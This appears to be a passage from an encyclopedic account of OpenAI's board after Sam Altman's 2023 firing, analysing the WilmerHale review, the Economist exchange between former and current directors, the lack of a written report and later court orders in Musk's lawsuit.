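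Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. It is unclear whether it had wanted more. Fortune (2023) relayed a report by The Verge that both Altman and Microsoft were seeking seats on the larger board that the initial three would assemble, but Nadella has said publicly that Microsoft did not want one. Microsoft's earlier conduct supports his account. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI gave it the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but according to the CMA it never used that right. The 2023 agreements contained no such right.

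Microsoft gave up the observer seat in July 2024, after about eight months. It told OpenAI in a letter that the role had provided insight into the board's work "without compromising its independence" and that it was now confident in the company's direction. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) noted that the move removed a potential concern for antitrust regulators. By then, authorities in the European Union, the United States and Britain were examining the partnership (ABC News' *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat*). OpenAI had reportedly been planning to offer a similar seat to Phil Schiller, an Apple executive, but it decided to have no observers. The board kept growing and had ten members by January 2025, with Altman the only OpenAI executive among them.

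Summers was a contested choice from the start. Axios' *Who is Larry Summers, the controversial pick to join OpenAI's board* (2023) described his part in deregulating financial derivatives before the 2008 crisis, his remarks at Harvard about men's and women's aptitude for science, and his reported friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, whose flight logs included Summers' name. In November 2025 a US House committee released emails showing that the two had been close. Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" of staying in contact with Epstein, according to Bloomberg Government's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025). He resigned from OpenAI's board on November 19, two days after announcing that he would step back from public commitments (iHeart's *Larry Summers Resigns From OpenAI Board Amid Epstein Fallout* (2025)). Taylor and D'Angelo were still directors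 when the trial took place the following spring.

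## The WilmerHale review and Altman's return to the board

The departing directors had secured an investigation into the firing, but they gave up control over it when they left. Taylor and Summers ran it as the new board's two-person Special Committee. They hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI announced that the review was over and that Altman would get his board seat back.

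### How the review worked

Boards often hire an outside law firm when a complaint concerns their own chief executive. A committee of directors becomes the firm's client, sets the scope of the inquiry, receives the lawyers' conclusions and decides what to publish. The lawyers owe their duties to the committee and not to the staff or the public, so the review can be independent of the chief executive but never of the committee. What the lawyers learn is normally privileged, but the privilege belongs to the company, which can waive it. Employees who talk to the lawyers therefore can't count on keeping the conversation from their employer.

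In their messages of November 29, 2023, Altman said all three members of the initial board, including D'Angelo, would oversee the review, while Taylor promised an independent committee. D'Angelo was not on the committee, which was sensible, since he had voted to fire Altman and was an obvious witness. Taylor and Summers interviewed several firms and picked Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. Some later accounts wrongly say that Altman chose them.

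Taylor and Summers were not entirely detached either, since they had helped reach the agreement that brought Altman back. Concluding that he must go would have restarted the crisis they had just helped end.

According to OpenAI, WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with the prior board, its advisers and OpenAI executives. The lawyers examined management and governance complaints that had reached the prior board, and issues they identified themselves. Their stated mandate was broad enough to cover the accusations in Sutskever's memo.

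During the inquiry, Altman's critics worried that its design might not encourage candor, according to Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024). They were especially concerned about current employees, who might fear reprisals unless the lawyers promised them confidentiality. OpenAI wrote that many employees had cooperated, but did not say in its announcement whether the lawyers had promised them confidentiality.

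### The summary of findings

OpenAI published a summary of roughly 400 words, about half of it on the findings. The Special Committee released it and WilmerHale's lawyers did not sign it, so the public has only the client's account of their conclusions.

WilmerHale's central finding, which nobody disputes, was that a breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman led to the firing. Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary does not explain what caused the breakdown. The finding is consistent with either Altman deceiving the directors or the directors misjudging him.

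WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement of November 17, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This finding counts against theories that the directors were hiding another motive, such as alarm over a research breakthrough. But it doesn't establish whether Altman had been less than candid, because the directors could have reported their reasons accurately and still been wrong about the facts.

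The review found that the directors expected the firing to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. It also found that they acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. This is the harshest part of the summary for the directors, and Sutskever later made a similar criticism under oath, saying the board had rushed.

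The sentence in the summary that drew the most attention contains two findings: that the board "acted within its broad discretion" in firing Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Directors may usually keep or dismiss a chief executive as they judge best, unless his conduct is so serious that keeping him would breach their duties. WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct fell short of that, so the prior board was entitled to fire him and the new board was entitled to take him back. The summary contains no judgment on whether either decision was wise. Gerut took the sentence to mean that the board was absolved but should not have fired Altman, and the second half of that reading is mistaken.

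OpenAI did not publish the standard the lawyers applied, and no general rule of corporate law obliges directors to fire a chief executive who has misled them. The finding therefore does not show that the lawyers found no lies. It would come close to clearing Altman if their standard was that lying to a board always requires dismissal. If the lawyers had concluded that Altman was honest with the board, OpenAI would have had every reason to say so plainly.

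### The finding on safety

WilmerHale found that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. The finding on safety seems at first to contradict Toner. She said in May 2024 that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, so the directors could not know how well those processes were working (quoted in Fortune, 2024). McCauley's accusation about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo is similar.

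The two accounts are compatible if the directors doubted Altman's honesty on several subjects, including safety. A board can think a product is safe enough and still object that the chief executive misinformed it about the safety checks. Axios' sources similarly said the old board's concerns were with Altman and not with the technology, although the board saw safe development as a large part of its job.

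This distinction is easy to miss. Scott Bickley, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CIO Dive that the review had cleared Altman of allegations that he pushed staff to get around product safety. The summary contains no such finding. WilmerHale's published conclusion is about why the directors acted, and it would be true whether or not Altman had misled them about a safety review.

The part of WilmerHale's finding about investors is harder to reconcile with later evidence, since coverage of the 2026 trial listed Altman's dealings with investors among the directors' main worries. Both could still be right, because that part covered only OpenAI's statements to them.

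### The decisions of March 8, 2024

The board endorsed the rehiring of Altman and Brockman on the Special Committee's recommendation and expressed full confidence in both. Taylor called the conclusion unanimous. That supports Altman, because D'Angelo was still a director and knew the case against Altman at first hand. The support is limited, however, because D'Angelo had already accepted Altman's return in November, and reversing it in March would have put the company at risk a second time.

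The board's confidence in Brockman is harder to assess. The directors removed him as chair on the day they fired Altman, but OpenAI published no finding about Brockman's conduct.

Altman rejoined the board. Brockman did not, although Gerut reported that both would. The board also elected three new directors:

- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former chief executive of the Gates Foundation
- Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony
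- Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart

This brought the board to seven members. Desmond-Hellmann was one of the people Nadella had suggested to Altman by text in November. Her election wasn't part of the November agreement, and the texts don't show whether Nadella's suggestion influenced it.

OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and new board committees, including one on mission and strategy. It set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline was needed, but OpenAI announced it on the day the review ended, too late for anyone who had wanted to report anonymously during the interviews.

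Altman told reporters that he was "pleased this whole thing is over" and thanked Taylor, Summers and WilmerHale for a thorough investigation. Toner and McCauley responded the same day: "As we told the investigators, deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable." OpenAI told Axios that it would release nothing beyond its post, so outsiders could not learn how the lawyers had assessed these accusations.

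### The exchange in The Economist

On May 26, 2024, Toner and McCauley stood by their decision in an article in The Economist. They argued that the board had a duty to provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that they saw Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs for OpenAI's ability to govern itself. They also wrote that Altman had weakened the board's oversight of key decisions and safety rules, and that many executives had brought them serious concerns about the culture he was creating (The Decoder, 2024).

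Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine within days, writing that they did not accept the former directors' claims about events at OpenAI. They said their first step after the prior board asked them to serve had been to commission an outside review, and that both women had given it ample input. This is a fair answer to any suggestion that the lawyers ignored the accusers, but it doesn't show whether the lawyers believed them.

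Taylor and Summers then went further than the summary, claiming that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern necessitated" replacing Altman. They cited the finding that the decision did not arise from product safety concerns, but a finding about why the directors acted doesn't settle whether the facts required replacing him. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, called their argument a straw man, because the board had given a lack of candor as its reason and had never claimed an immediate safety emergency. He is right about the statement of November 17, but Toner and McCauley had raised safety themselves by the time Taylor and Summers wrote.

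Taylor and Summers added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. This is useful evidence of how he worked with the new board, but much weaker evidence of how he had treated the old one, since a chief executive who has just lost his job over candor has a strong reason to be careful with the next board.

They also addressed the complaint that the board had not known about the launch of ChatGPT. They wrote that OpenAI had released it as a research project and built it on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That makes the failure to tell the board less alarming, but it doesn't contradict Toner's account of how she found out.

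### The missing written report

In April 2026, the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that no written report of the WilmerHale review existed. For the two years before that, outsiders could suppose that OpenAI was withholding a longer document. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow said they had confirmed that WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings. He said that many legal experts he consulted found this extraordinary and that many people at OpenAI were shocked.

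Farrow and Marantz also asked whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had received those briefings. Altman answered that he believed everyone who joined the board afterward had. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie. Farrow judged that Altman's answer appeared untrue, but allowed that he might have been misinformed. The contradiction rests on one unnamed source, though Farrow also said that some board members were complaining that the briefing should have happened, which suggests they had not received it.

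If the source is right, some or all of the directors who joined from March 2024 onward may have known only what OpenAI published about the review on its website, even though they were responsible for supervising Altman.

The lawyers defended their review as careful and independent, and one OpenAI director thought no written report was needed. A committee can reasonably want only oral briefings, because a document can leak and opponents in a lawsuit can try to obtain it. Musk had first sued OpenAI about a week before the review ended, so the risk from lawsuits was immediate. But a written report can be kept confidential, and without one, later directors have to depend on what Taylor, Summers and the lawyers remember.

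The nature of the accusations makes the gap more serious. Marantz told WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that he and Farrow had found no single smoking gun, only an accumulation of small patterns of behavior. A lawyer could report on one alleged theft in a sentence, but a claim that someone misled colleagues over several years depends on many incidents, each with a possible innocent explanation. Readers can judge that claim only by going through the incidents.

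Farrow contrasted the OpenAI review with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. The main facts of the comparison are accurate. Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, which merged with another firm in 2004 to form WilmerHale, advised the board committees behind both reports. The Enron report of 2002 has about 200 pages and the WorldCom report of 2003 has more than 300. However, Enron and WorldCom were publicly traded companies that had gone bankrupt after huge accounting failures, and federal investigators were already involved, so their boards faced pressure to publish that OpenAI's did not. The precedents show that a committee can publish a detailed account when it wants to, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI broke with normal practice for a private company. The better argument for publication is that a charity controlled OpenAI and its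 directors had removed Altman in the name of the charity's public mission.

### Court orders and shareholders' rights

The courts have since revealed part of what OpenAI did not publish. In July 2025, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents related to the firing, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). Eslinger's *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (2025) reported that the reason was their relevance to Musk's claims of fraud and breach of charitable trust.

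In October, Hixson also ordered Sutskever to hand over the "Brockman memo" and to sit for a second deposition about his stake in OpenAI. The memo was about Brockman, although MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) described it as written by him. According to MLex (2025), Judge Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order on October 31 and wrote that the board had reviewed the memo before firing Altman. The prior directors therefore had written material on both Altman and Brockman, in whom the new board later expressed full confidence.

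These orders gave Musk's lawyers evidence about the firing but did not lead to a public test of the review. Before the trial, Musk asked the judge to exclude WilmerHale's investigation and findings, partly because, he argued, OpenAI had selectively disclosed privileged material. Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Witnesses could testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but defense witnesses could not tell the jury that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, because that would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She also saw no basis for admitting OpenAI's announcement of the results.

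Her ruling was about what the jury should hear, and she did not find that the review was poor. The ruling deprived OpenAI of a favorable exhibit. It also meant that the trial barely examined the quality of the review, despite much testimony about Altman's honesty.

Farrow suggested another way to get the records. If OpenAI went public, he said, shareholders could demand them under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. That section lets stockholders inspect certain records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and they don't need to wait for a public listing. One obstacle is that the Special Committee belonged to the nonprofit's board, while investors now hold shares in a separate public benefit corporation. Delaware also narrowed the law in 2025, so stockholders can mostly get only formal records, such as minutes and papers given to directors, and oral briefings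 may have left few of those. OpenAI could also claim attorney-client privilege, which courts set aside for shareholders only when they show good cause.

A director of the nonprofit has a broader right to inspect its records than any shareholder of the company. The board members who think they should have been briefed are therefore best placed to ask what WilmerHale found.
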